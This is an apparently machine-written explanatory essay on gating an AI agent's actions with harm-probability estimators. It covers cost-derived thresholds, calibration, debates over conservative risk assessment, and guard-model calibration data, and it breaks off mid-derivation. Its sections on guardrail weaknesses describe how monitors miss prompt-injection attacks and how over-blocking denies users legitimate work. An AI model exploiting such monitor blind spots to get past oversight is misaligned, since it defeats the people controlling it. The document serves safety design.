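# Calibrated or pessimistic harm estimates as the gate on an AI agent's actions

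## How does an estimated probability of harm decide what an agent may do?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It edits files, sends messages and runs commands on computers that other people depend on, and some of these actions cause harm. One way to limit the harm is to put a gate between proposing an action and executing it. A separate model estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the action runs only if the estimate is at or below a threshold set in advance.

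Some researchers want the estimate to be deliberately too high rather than as accurate as possible, because they think a missed disaster does far more harm than a needless refusal. Lenders and doctors face a similar choice when they act on a predicted risk, and part of the mathematics comes from work on their problems.

### One pass through the gate

The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a directory. The estimator receives the proposal and its context, such as the user's instruction and the current state of the machine, and returns *p*, the estimated probability that the action would cause harm in that context. The gate compares *p* with the threshold. If *p* is low enough, the action runs, the machine changes state, and the agent proposes its next step.

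If the estimated probability of harm, *p*, is too high, the gate blocks the action. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its interface, the guardrail briefly explains each refusal to the agent, which then proposes a revised action from the same state. Other gates pass the case to a person.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed the Scientist AI guardrail, which the research organisation LawZero is developing. The guardrail would estimate the probability that another AI's action leads to harm and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate already in use, a classifier that approves actions in the coding agent Claude Code. This classifier outputs yes or no, not a probability.

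### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of which would do harm. The estimator always returns one of three values, and the threshold is 1%.

| Estimated probability of harm | Actions | Harmful | Harmless | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 | 7,992 | runs |
| 2% | 1,600 | 32 | 1,568 | blocks |
| 15% | 400 | 60 | 340 | blocks |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | |

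The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate lets through, here 8 of 100, or 8%. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops, here 1,908 of 9,900, or about 19%. Statisticians call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. Because harmful actions are rare, 95% of the 2,000 actions that the gate blocked were harmless, so a user who sees only the refusals will think the gate is much worse than it is.

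Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. At a 2% threshold, the false-block rate falls to about 3%, but the miss rate rises to 40%. A better estimator can lower both rates, up to a point. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that for some rules no gate can avoid both errors. If a language model can produce any finite string, and no algorithm can decide which strings the rule forbids, then every check that stops all the forbidden strings also stops infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem doesn't account for how often each string occurs, so it sets no minimum error rate for a gate in ordinary use.

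The estimator in the table is calibrated, meaning that its estimated probabilities match how often harm occurs. Of the 1,600 actions it puts at 2%, 32 (2%) turn out harmful, and the estimates in the other two rows also match. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the formal condition that, for every value *v* the predictor returns, the average outcome among cases with that value is *v*, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0.

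Calibration alone does little to make a gate useful. An estimator that gave every action a 1% probability of harm would be perfectly calibrated, since 1% of all the actions are harmful, but the gate would have to allow every action or block every action. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, uses the same construction to separate calibration from informativeness. The constant estimate lacks discrimination, the ability to give harmful actions higher probabilities than harmless ones.

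Conversely, estimates can rank actions correctly and still be wrong. Multiplying every estimate in the table by five, to 0.5%, 10% and 75%, leaves the ranking unchanged, so discrimination is as good as before, but every estimate is now too high. *Calibration*, a paper on risk models in medicine, warns that a model can separate high-risk from low-risk patients well and still give risks that are too high for all of them.

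### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a harmless action is worth *B* to the user and a harmful one costs *L*. Blocking is worth zero. Running an action with harm probability *p* then brings, on average,

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

This is positive when *B* > *p*(*B* + *L*), so the gate should run the action when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, the threshold is 1%. At that probability of harm, running the action and blocking it have the same expected value. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version, in which each of the four outcomes (run or block, harmful or harmless) has its own cost.

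The table confirms the rule. At a threshold of 1%, the gate earns 7,992 from harmless actions and loses 8 × 99 = 792 to harmful ones, for a total of 7,200. Raising the threshold to 2% allows another 1,568 harmless actions but also 32 harmful ones, which lose 3,168, so the total drops to 5,600. Running every action brings the total to zero, the same as blocking every action. An estimator that assigns every action a 1% probability of harm therefore earns nothing, whether the gate allows them all or blocks them all.

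Calibration matters once the threshold comes from costs. An estimator that reports a quarter of the true frequency of harm still ranks the actions correctly, but it gives the 2% group an estimate of 0.5%. The gate then allows those actions, which leaves the user 1,600 worse off.

The formula also shows how someone weighs two harms, given the threshold they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies this to medicine. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at a 20% risk are 1 to 4. Likewise, anyone who sets a gate at 0.01% implicitly treats a harmful action as 9,999 times as bad as a harmless one is good.

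The threshold can vary between actions. In Elkan's credit-card example, approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment earns the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should approve a $100 payment up to a fraud probability of about 15%, but a $10,000 payment only up to about 2%, so it should refuse some large payments even when they are very probably legitimate.

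Elkan also warns that every cost must be measured from the same baseline. Entering the value of a harmless action both as a cost of blocking it and as a gain from running it counts that value twice. In the example with *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, this error raises the threshold from 1% to 2/101, or about 2%.

A third option is to send the action to a person for review. Suppose a review costs 0.5, half the value of a harmless action, and the reviewer is always right. Review then beats running the action once *pL* exceeds 0.5, which happens when *p* is about 0.5%, and it beats blocking until *p* reaches 50%. Both blocked groups in the table would go to the reviewer, and the total would rise from 7,200 to 8,108. A reviewer who approves everything would add the cost without removing any of the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule for a whole stream of actions,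 which is to review all of them if the expected harm of an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If one unchecked error leads to others, the best policy can be to review only some of the actions. When the expected harm is a third of the review cost, the paper's formula gives a review rate of about a fifth.

### When blocking does harm

Except in the credit-card case, all of this arithmetic gave blocking a value of zero. That is reasonable for a command that the agent can retry tomorrow, but not when something bad will happen unless the agent acts. For example, if the agent is supposed to cut off an intruder who is copying a database, blocking the agent gives the intruder more time to copy it.

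*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the example of the red stop button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, and doing so is generally safe, but an unwarranted stop can itself injure riders. The EU's AI Act accordingly requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", although Perez notes that such requirements seldom specify what a safe state is. Similarly, Amer and colleagues point out that a guardrail that withholds permissible answers may withhold a warning or remedy that somebody needed.

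The formula can include a loss *D* from blocking the action. Running it is then the better choice when (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* > −*D*, so the threshold becomes (*B* + *D*) / (*B* + *L*). With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, increasing *D* from 0 to 10 raises the threshold from 1% to 11%. At *D* = 99, where blocking is as bad as the harm, the threshold reaches 100% and blocking is never the better choice.

Designers of gates know they are assuming that withholding an answer is the conservative option, but they handle this assumption differently. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure how much releasing an answer raises the odds of harm compared with withholding it. They state the assumption explicitly and write that where abstaining carries its own risk, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and an agent needs a conservative default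 action.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) assigns an explicit penalty to abstaining. Its gate allows an action only if the expected loss exceeds neither that penalty nor a fixed loss limit, and only if the probability of exceeding the limit is small enough. An action that fails either test based on the fixed limit stays blocked however much harm inaction does, so the penalty can make the gate stricter but never more lenient. An operator may want this, but it is a different policy from minimising expected loss.

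### Chance and ignorance

Two actions can have the same 2% estimate of harm for different reasons. Suppose an agent wants to restart a server, and thousands of earlier restarts have shown that servers of this type fail on one restart in fifty. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the outcome itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, which a forecaster can't predict with more than 50% accuracy even with more data. Now suppose the agent wants to run an unfamiliar script, and the estimator assigns a 98% probability that the script is harmless every time and a 2% probability that it wipes the disk every time. This uncertainty is epistemic: it comes from lack of knowledge, and reading the script would remove it.

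The cost rule correctly treats the restart and the script alike when each runs on one machine. Their risks differ when each runs on a hundred machines at once. The restarts will produce two failures on average, with an 87% chance of at least one if the machines fail independently. The script will almost certainly do no damage, but there is a 2% chance that it destroys all hundred disks.

The sensible response also depends on the source of the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends asking the user when the request is ambiguous, and looking the fact up or deferring when the agent lacks knowledge. A gate that receives only a 2% probability of harm has no basis for choosing between these responses. It is also hard to separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. The usual method measures disagreement among plausible models, but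 a deployed language model is a single fixed set of weights, so the method attributes all its uncertainty to chance. The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the model one starts from. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that a coin toss stops being pure chance for anyone who knows the coin's full physical state.

### Two places to put the caution

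Nobody in this debate is against caution. They differ over where it belongs, and epistemic uncertainty is what makes the difference matter.

One position is to report the best estimate and put the caution in the threshold. An operator who fears harm more raises *L* from 99 to 999, which lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.1% without changing the estimator. A hospital and a games studio can then use the same estimator with different thresholds, and anybody can inspect the value judgement because it is a single visible number. Simeone shows that acting on a calibrated estimate as though it were the true probability is optimal, on average, among all rules that use only the estimate. Calibration also lets the operator forecast harm, since 8,000 actions at 0.1% will include about eight harmful ones, and the operator can plan for them. The guarantee can fail in any particular case, and it requires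 the estimates to be calibrated on the actions that the gate evaluates.

The other position is to build the caution into the estimate by reporting a number above the best guess, with a wider margin where the estimator knows less. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that an average over competing theories can understate the danger when the correct theory is in the minority, so they look for theories that are cautious but still plausible. Simeone's reason is statistical. A frequency from a finite sample understates the probability of harm about half the time, so the remedy is to plan for the worst probability consistent with the data. The size of the margin depends heavily on the method. Suppose an action has done harm once in 1,000 runs, so that the best estimate is 0.1%. A general-purpose bound that Simeone quotes adds 4.7 percentage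 points at 95% confidence, so a gate set at 1% would block the action until some 27,000 runs had shown the same rate. An exact binomial limit, also at 95%, puts the probability at no more than about 0.47%, so the same gate allows the action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it.

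## Is overstating the risk any different from lowering the threshold?

Overstating the risk often has the same effect as lowering the threshold. A gate with a 1% threshold whose estimator triples every probability of harm blocks the same actions as a gate with calibrated estimates and a threshold of 0.33%. The two differ when the overstatement varies from one action to another, or when somebody relies on the estimates without knowing that they are too high.

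### What calibration guarantees

The case for calibrated estimates starts from a guarantee that holds whatever the stakes. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) divides this guarantee into "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that people who treat calibrated estimates as true probabilities suffer, on average, exactly the loss they expected. No regrets means that no other way of turning the same estimates into actions would have given them a lower average loss.

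When the estimates are calibrated, a share *v* of the actions with estimate *v* do harm, so the threshold derived from *B* and *L* picks whichever of running and blocking has the better average outcome. A gate that receives only the estimate can't distinguish between these actions, so it can't improve on that choice. This holds for any *B* and *L*, so the estimator's builder doesn't need to know which values its users have.

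Conversely, if an estimator is miscalibrated, there is some set of payoffs for which a user would do better by correcting the estimates before acting on them. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives the example of a forecaster who says 0.4 when the true probability is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.8. A user who knows this can correct the forecasts and trust the results. A user who doesn't may lose payoff by trusting the raw forecasts, and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* uses that loss to measure miscalibration.

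Real estimators are never perfectly calibrated. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) studied how a user should allow for that. In their example, a doctor should treat anyone whose true risk is above 5%, because treating a patient who needs it does 19 times as much good as an unnecessary treatment does harm. If predictions are somewhat off, a patient with a predicted risk of 4% may have a true risk above 5%, so the doctor may need a different threshold for predicted risk. Rothblum and Yona choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the benefit lost compared with the best threshold in hindsight.

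The same reasoning applies to a gate with *B* = 1 and *L* = 99. Suppose the true frequency of harm may differ from the estimate by up to 1.5 percentage points. At a 1% threshold, the gate may run actions with a true risk of 2.5%, which lose 1.5 each on average. It may also block harmless actions, but blocking one forgoes only 1, because a risk can't be below zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% makes the two worst cases equal, at 1 each. If the estimates are never off by more than one point, the worst cases are already equal and the threshold should stay at 1%. Doubt about the estimator can therefore justify a stricter gate, but only when the possible error is large compared with the threshold. Rothblum and Yona put this caution entirely into the threshold and leave the predictions unchanged. In brain-injury data, they found realistic cases where the more cautious threshold led to better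 decisions.

### Acting on a partly calibrated forecast

Full calibration is a reasonable aim for an estimator that returns a single probability of harm. It is much harder when the estimator gives separate probabilities for lost data, leaked secrets, wasted money and so on. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) notes that the number of samples needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes.

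Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, asked what a cautious person should do with a forecast that has passed only some tests of calibration. Each test is a function *h* of the forecast. Writing *f*(*X*) for the forecast in case *X* and *Y* for the outcome, the forecaster passes if

E[*h*(*f*(*X*)) · (*Y* − *f*(*X*))] = 0,

meaning that its errors average to zero when weighted by *h*. A forecaster that passes every possible test is fully calibrated. One that passes fewer leaves room for many different patterns of true risk, all consistent with the test results. The cautious user considers the worst of these patterns for each policy, and picks the policy that does best by that standard. This is a minimax rule. If the forecaster has passed no tests, the user ignores it and plays safe.

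The minimax policy's extra caution disappears entirely once the forecaster passes one particular test for each available action, rather than shrinking gradually as the forecaster passes more tests. Passing these tests makes the forecaster "decision calibrated", a term from *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, although Kiyani and colleagues use a slightly stronger version. A gate can either run or block an agent's action, so there are two tests. The average estimate must equal the frequency of harm among the actions the gate runs, and also among those it blocks.

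Following a decision-calibrated forecast has the same average payoff under every pattern of risk that fits the tests, because that payoff depends only on the total harm done by the actions that run. In one of those patterns the forecast is exactly right, and no policy does better in that case than following it. So no other policy has a better worst case.

If, in the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the group with the 2% estimate did harm 4% of the time and the group with the 15% estimate only 7% of the time, the estimator would be badly miscalibrated. But the 2,000 blocked actions would still include 92 harmful ones, as the estimates implied, and the gate would still earn 7,200. An operator with a 3% threshold, however, would run the 2% group expecting to gain about 533 and would lose about 533 instead. Kiyani and colleagues show that if one forecaster passes the tests for each user's decisions,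 all the users can take its forecasts at face value.

If the forecaster isn't decision calibrated, the minimax rule acts on the least favourable belief that the tests allow instead of the forecast itself. Many practitioners correct their forecasts in bins, so that the average forecast in each bin matches the frequency of the outcome. The least favourable belief is then the bin's average. Suppose we know only that the example's estimator is right on average for estimates below 5%. That bin holds 9,600 actions, 40 of them harmful, for an average of 0.42%. The minimax rule runs them all and earns 5,600. Trusting the individual estimates would earn 7,200 if they were right, but only 4,000 if all 40 harmful actions were among those with the 0.1% estimate. The minimax rule allows more actions here than trusting the estimates would, so being cautious about a forecast doesn't always mean blocking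 more actions.

Kiyani and colleagues tried their rule on two datasets, using one to choose staffing levels at a bike-sharing scheme and the other to choose how much to invest in Californian housing. They trained a small neural network to minimise squared error, which makes the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts. This was the only calibration test they relied on. They compared following the forecast with following the minimax rule, both on ordinary data and on altered outcomes that still satisfied the test.

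| Average payoff | Follow the forecast | Minimax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bikes, ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, worst case for following the forecast | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Bikes, worst case for the minimax rule | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| Housing, ordinary data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, worst case for following the forecast | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Housing, worst case for the minimax rule | 0.160 | 0.164 |

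The minimax rule lowered the payoff by 2% to 4% on ordinary data and raised it by 5% to 7% when outcomes were altered to create the worst case for following the forecast. The loss on ordinary data was small, but the protection was also limited, since the rule recovered less than a quarter of the payoff lost to the altered outcomes. None of these decisions involved a rare and very large loss, so the figures are weak evidence of how much payoff a gate would give up by being cautious.

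### When one threshold can copy the inflation

Suppose an estimator reports *g*(*p*) instead of its calibrated estimate *p*, where *g* is strictly increasing. The gate runs an action when *g*(*p*) ≤ *t*, which is the same condition as *p* ≤ *g*⁻¹(*t*), where *g*⁻¹ is the inverse of *g*. Overstating the risk in this way therefore blocks the same actions as keeping the calibrated estimates and lowering the threshold to *g*⁻¹(*t*), so the miss rate and false-block rate are also the same. If *t* = 1%, tripling every estimate is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 0.33%, and adding half a percentage point to every estimate is equivalent to lowering it to 0.5%.

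With *B* = 1, the operator could also have lowered the threshold to 0.33% by raising *L* from 99 to 299, so tripling the estimates amounts to treating harm as about three times as bad. Anyone with a long enough record of estimates and outcomes can also reverse the inflation. The standard technique of isotonic regression finds the increasing correction that best fits the record. Gopalan and colleagues proved that the usual algorithm for it performs about as well as the best correction of this kind, however the user weighs benefit and harm.

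All this fails if the surcharge depends on something besides *p*. Suppose instead that long experience puts the server restart's risk at 0.8%, and that the estimator's best guess for the unfamiliar script, based on little evidence, is 0.3%. A pessimistic estimator might add 0.1 percentage points to the restart and 2 to the script, raising the estimates to 0.9% and 2.3%. At a threshold of 1%, the gate allows the restart and blocks the script. No single threshold on the best guesses can do that, since any threshold that allows 0.8% also allows 0.3%. Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data, often uses penalties of this kind.

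Raising the harm estimate to account for epistemic uncertainty is different from lowering the threshold for every action, but the adjustment doesn't have to be hidden in the estimate. The estimator could report its best guess and its uncertainty separately, and the gate could apply a stricter threshold where the uncertainty is larger. The decisions would be the same, and the operator could see how much of each refusal was due to evidence of danger and how much to ignorance.

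There is also a serious argument that the surcharge is a mistake. In *The Perils of Prudence*, a critique of how US agencies assess cancer risks, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) compare two chemicals. A year's exposure to chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. A regulator who plans for the worst will prefer A, even though B's overall risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of A. Being risk-averse doesn't change which chemical is the better choice, because both have the same two possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer. By this reasoning, the gate in the example favors the wrong action, since the script is less likely to do harm than the restart.

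The argument depends on the 0.3% being a correct average over everything the estimator doesn't know. If scripts with thin evidence and a 0.3% estimate actually do harm 2% of the time, raising the estimate corrects an error, and a better calibrated estimate would already include the increase. The argument also applies to a single exposure, not to a script that runs on a hundred machines at once. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate deaths, but add that anyone who disagrees should give the large accident more weight and leave its probability alone. In a gate, that means assigning a larger *L* to actions that could do damage everywhere at once.

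### What hidden inflation costs

Even if raising every harm estimate by the same amount has the same effect on the agent's actions as lowering the threshold, the designer's choice between them matters once other people use the estimates.

Suppose a hospital and a games studio both use the estimator from the example, and its developer triples every estimate without telling them. The hospital has *L* = 99 and a threshold of 1%. Its decisions don't change, because the lowest group rises only from 0.1% to 0.3%. The studio has *L* = 19 and a threshold of 5%. With the original estimates, it would run the two lower groups and earn 8,800. Tripling raises the 2% group to 6%, so the studio's gate blocks that group and the total falls to 7,840. The developer has in effect set the studio's threshold without knowing anything about its business.

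Caution can also be applied twice, when a developer inflates the risk estimates and an operator sets a strict threshold, each for defensible reasons but without knowing what the other has done. Suppose the operator considers a harm 499 times as bad as a successful action is good, and so sets the threshold at 0.2%. With calibrated estimates, the gate would allow 8,000 of the 10,000 actions, for a net benefit equal to 4,000 successful actions. With tripled estimates, it blocks all 10,000 and produces no benefit. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected policymakers who learn that estimates are inflated to begin discounting them, each by a different amount.

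Caution at several stages of one calculation can overstate the risk by a surprising amount. For example, an estimator might multiply the chance that a command reaches live data by the chance that no backup exists, and then by several other factors. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, analysed the effect of using a high value for every factor, also known as "creeping safety". Suppose there are five independent lognormal factors, meaning that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve, and all have the same standard deviation *σ* on the log scale. On that scale, the 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645*σ* above its median. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so using the 95th percentile for each gives a result 5 × 1.645*σ* = 8.22*σ* above the product's median. But independent variations partly cancel, so the product's standard deviation is only √5 × *σ* = 2.24*σ*.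 The result is therefore 8.22 / 2.24 = 3.68 standard deviations above the median, which is close to the 99.99th percentile.

A designer who wanted a 5% chance of understating the risk instead gets a chance of about 1 in 8,500. To put the product at its 95th percentile, the designer should have set each factor at about its 77th. How far the result overstates the average risk depends on *σ*. If *σ* is 0.5, each factor's 95th percentile is about twice its average, and the product is about 33 times the average risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser make the same point more simply by showing that doubling each of five factors multiplies the result by 32.

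### The same dispute among regulators

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deliberately estimated cancer risks on the high side. Its 1986 guidelines sought a "plausible upper bound" rather than a best estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection was that the exaggeration was uneven. If substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator who then bans B may drive people to the more dangerous substance. Some of the unevenness was perverse because assessors relied on the most sensitive species tested. The bias therefore grew as researchers tested more species, even though an allowance for uncertainty should shrink as evidence comes in.

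In 1985 the EPA decided to cut the amount of lead in petrol, and critics warned that this would increase the amount of benzene, a carcinogen. The agency had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the ordinary concentration, but for lead it counted only harms documented near everyday levels. This badly overstated benzene's risk relative to lead's. The bias did no damage in this case because lead still looked far worse. The EPA thought the cut might prevent 5,000 deaths a year, compared with fewer than four cancer cases a year from benzene at service stations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputed the criticism of agency estimates in *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, a letter to the magazine that had published it, replying that it already used best estimates.

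Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, later measured the effect in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. They recalculated the risks at 141 sites using average values for contamination, length of exposure and the amount people swallow. The EPA's estimates were 27 times higher than theirs. With the averages, more than 40% of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the range where it was optional. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993) argues that the EPA overshot its own target. The agency had decided that no more than 5% to 10% of the exposed population should face a risk above its goal, but the cautious assumptions in its later guidance combined to go well beyond that.

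Not all of the 27-fold gap is exaggeration, though. Some people do live beside a site for decades, and a high value for length of exposure is accurate for them. A regulator who uses that value to protect them is choosing whom to protect, since an average over the population would hide their risk. *The Superfund Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises a similar objection, that counting total cases gives little weight to a threat that falls on only a few people.

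The EPA defended its approach in *Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* (2004). Its policy was to avoid both knowingly underestimating a risk and grossly overestimating it. It pointed out that Congress often requires such caution, as when the Clean Air Act demands "an ample margin of safety", and that EPA staff usually give decision-makers a central estimate as well as a high one. The EPA accepted the arithmetic of compounding for factors with equal spread, but replied that real factors are rarely like that. If the concentration of a chemical varies a thousandfold and everything else varies by a quarter, using high values for everything else hardly changes the result. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, had likewise found that caution compounds dramatically in some cases and only slightly in others.

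A stronger reply appeared in the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994), which one member of a divided expert committee wrote on behalf of the members who favoured caution. When uncertainty is wide and lopsided, a few very bad possibilities can pull the average above the 95th percentile. The EPA illustrates this with 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the others contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1, but the average is about 19 (the EPA prints 1.947, a misplaced decimal point). In the example of five lognormal factors, each factor's average reaches its 95th percentile when one standard deviation means a factor of about 27 in either direction. Multiplying the five 95th percentiles then doesn't overstate the average risk. The same procedure can therefore exaggerate a risk thirtyfold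 or not at all, depending on how much the assessors know about each factor.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because neither wants to use the most likely value. Nichols and Zeckhauser consider a chemical with a 90% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 10,000. They recommend the weighted average, about 2 in 100,000, which is nearly twice the most likely figure and about a fifth of the cautious one. The *Plausible Conservatism* appendix treats the average as the minimum and recommends going above it, because the public minds needless deaths more than needless spending.

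Its example is a traveller on the way to an airport, who may find no queue or a 20-minute queue and would sensibly allow for the longer one. The traveller can do this without believing that the long queue is likely, just by knowing the odds and minding a missed plane more than a longer wait for it. A single best guess of the queueing time would still be a poor basis for the decision, because the traveller also needs to know how bad the delay could get. A gate that only has to consider whether a harm of known severity will occur doesn't have this problem, because one probability describes all the odds.

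In *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), a policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission called for risk assessments that are "as realistic as practicable". It told staff to use them to remove unnecessary conservatism from the rules and to support new requirements where justified. One commenter on the draft feared that it leaned towards deregulation, while another feared an extra layer of regulation. According to Coyne's *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (2024), the statement was still guiding the agency's research nearly thirty years later.

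The commission kept much of its caution outside the estimate. Its principle of defence in depth requires a plant to have several barriers and backup systems, so that safety never depends entirely on any one element. An operator who applied the same principle to an AI agent would keep backups and restrict the agent's permissions even if the gate's estimates were well calibrated.

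## When does a calibrated estimate mislead the gate?

The case for calibrated estimates depends on being able to produce them. Researchers have measured the calibration of many guard models, which are language models that judge whether a text is harmful, and found that most are overconfident. Better training and simple corrections remove much of this error. But a low error on a test set is weaker evidence than it seems of how well a gate will work in use.

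### How well calibrated guard models are

The two usual measures are the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE), and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. For an estimate of 2%, the squared difference is 0.0004 if the action is harmless and 0.96 if it is harmful. A guard that always estimated 50% would score 0.25. The Brier score measures discrimination as well as calibration.

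The ECE measures only calibration. It sorts the estimates into bins, often ten, finds the gap between the average estimate and the frequency of harm in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Many papers apply the same calculation to a guard's confidence in its verdict, whether that verdict is "safe" or "harmful", and compare that confidence with how often the verdict is right.

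Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets of prompts and replies. These six show the range:

| Guard | Average Brier score | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.019–0.160 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.025–0.266 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.104 | 0.109 | 0.021–0.238 |
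| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.113 | 0.138 | 0.032–0.269 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.166 | 0.161 | 0.042–0.355 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.033–0.654 |

The last column matters most for a gate. Each of these guards was well calibrated on at least one dataset and badly calibrated on another. Granite Guardian's 0.654 comes from harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito, so its harm estimates there were unintentionally pessimistic.

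*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The general models had ECEs from 0.126 to 0.368, and all six were overconfident. The dedicated guards were better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general models.

Hu removed much of the overconfidence with a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every estimate by one constant. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). This cut the general models' errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The worst model needed a constant of 9, which turns an estimate of 0.1% into 32%. None of the verdicts changed, because they depended only on whether the estimate was above 50%. But a gate that blocks actions with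 an estimated risk of harm above 1% would allow an action rated 0.1% before this correction and block it afterwards.

In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that outputs only a label had a low expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. A guard that reasons before answering put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so an operator had almost no range in which to set a threshold.

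In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to read the first ten tokens (word fragments) of a language model's reply and estimate the probability that the finished reply will be unsafe. To obtain the target probabilities, they had the model finish each reply 16 times and took the share of unsafe endings. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, ProbGuard averaged a Brier score of 0.029 and an ECE of 0.037, while the best of 13 rivals averaged 0.142 and 0.131. This is a large improvement, but many of the rivals were designed to label finished replies. The targets also came from a judge model that Huang and colleagues had trained themselves, so the scores measure agreement with that judge.

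All these guards assess text. *NEXUS* (2026) is closer to an agent's gate because it scores an agent's whole plan, using nine features such as the plan's length and whether any step is irreversible. Fitting an S-shaped curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies cut its ECE about 6.5-fold. But the benchmark had only 428 synthetic cases, with about 64 in the test set.

An estimator can also have a low ECE while making the errors that matter most for a gate. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, an estimator that rated every action 0% would have an ECE of 0.01. That is far lower than the ECE of any guard in the table, yet a gate using this estimator would let every harmful action through. The estimator's Brier score would be 0.0100, only slightly worse than the 0.0090 of the calibrated estimator that earned the user 7,200.

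Biswas (2026) proved in *Confidently Wrong* that if a detector gives *m* attacks an estimate near zero, these misses add at most *m*/*N* to its ECE over *N* cases. This limit shrinks as attacks become rarer. Biswas tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. One detector had an ECE of 0.062 on a set of 838 documents, but 0.907 on the 60 attacks alone. Calling every document safe would have produced an ECE of about 0.07, so the detector's overall ECE was low almost entirely because most of the documents were harmless. Anyone choosing an estimator for a gate should therefore check its error on harmful cases separately.

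### When harm becomes more common

Suppose an estimator is calibrated and 1% of the agent's proposals are harmful. Then the agent starts reading web pages where attackers have planted instructions, and the harmful share rises to 20%. Assume nothing else changes, so harmful and harmless actions each get the same spread of scores as before.

Each score now means something different. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm at a given score rise in proportion to the overall odds of harm:

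new odds = old odds × (0.20/0.80) / (0.01/0.99) = old odds × 24.75.

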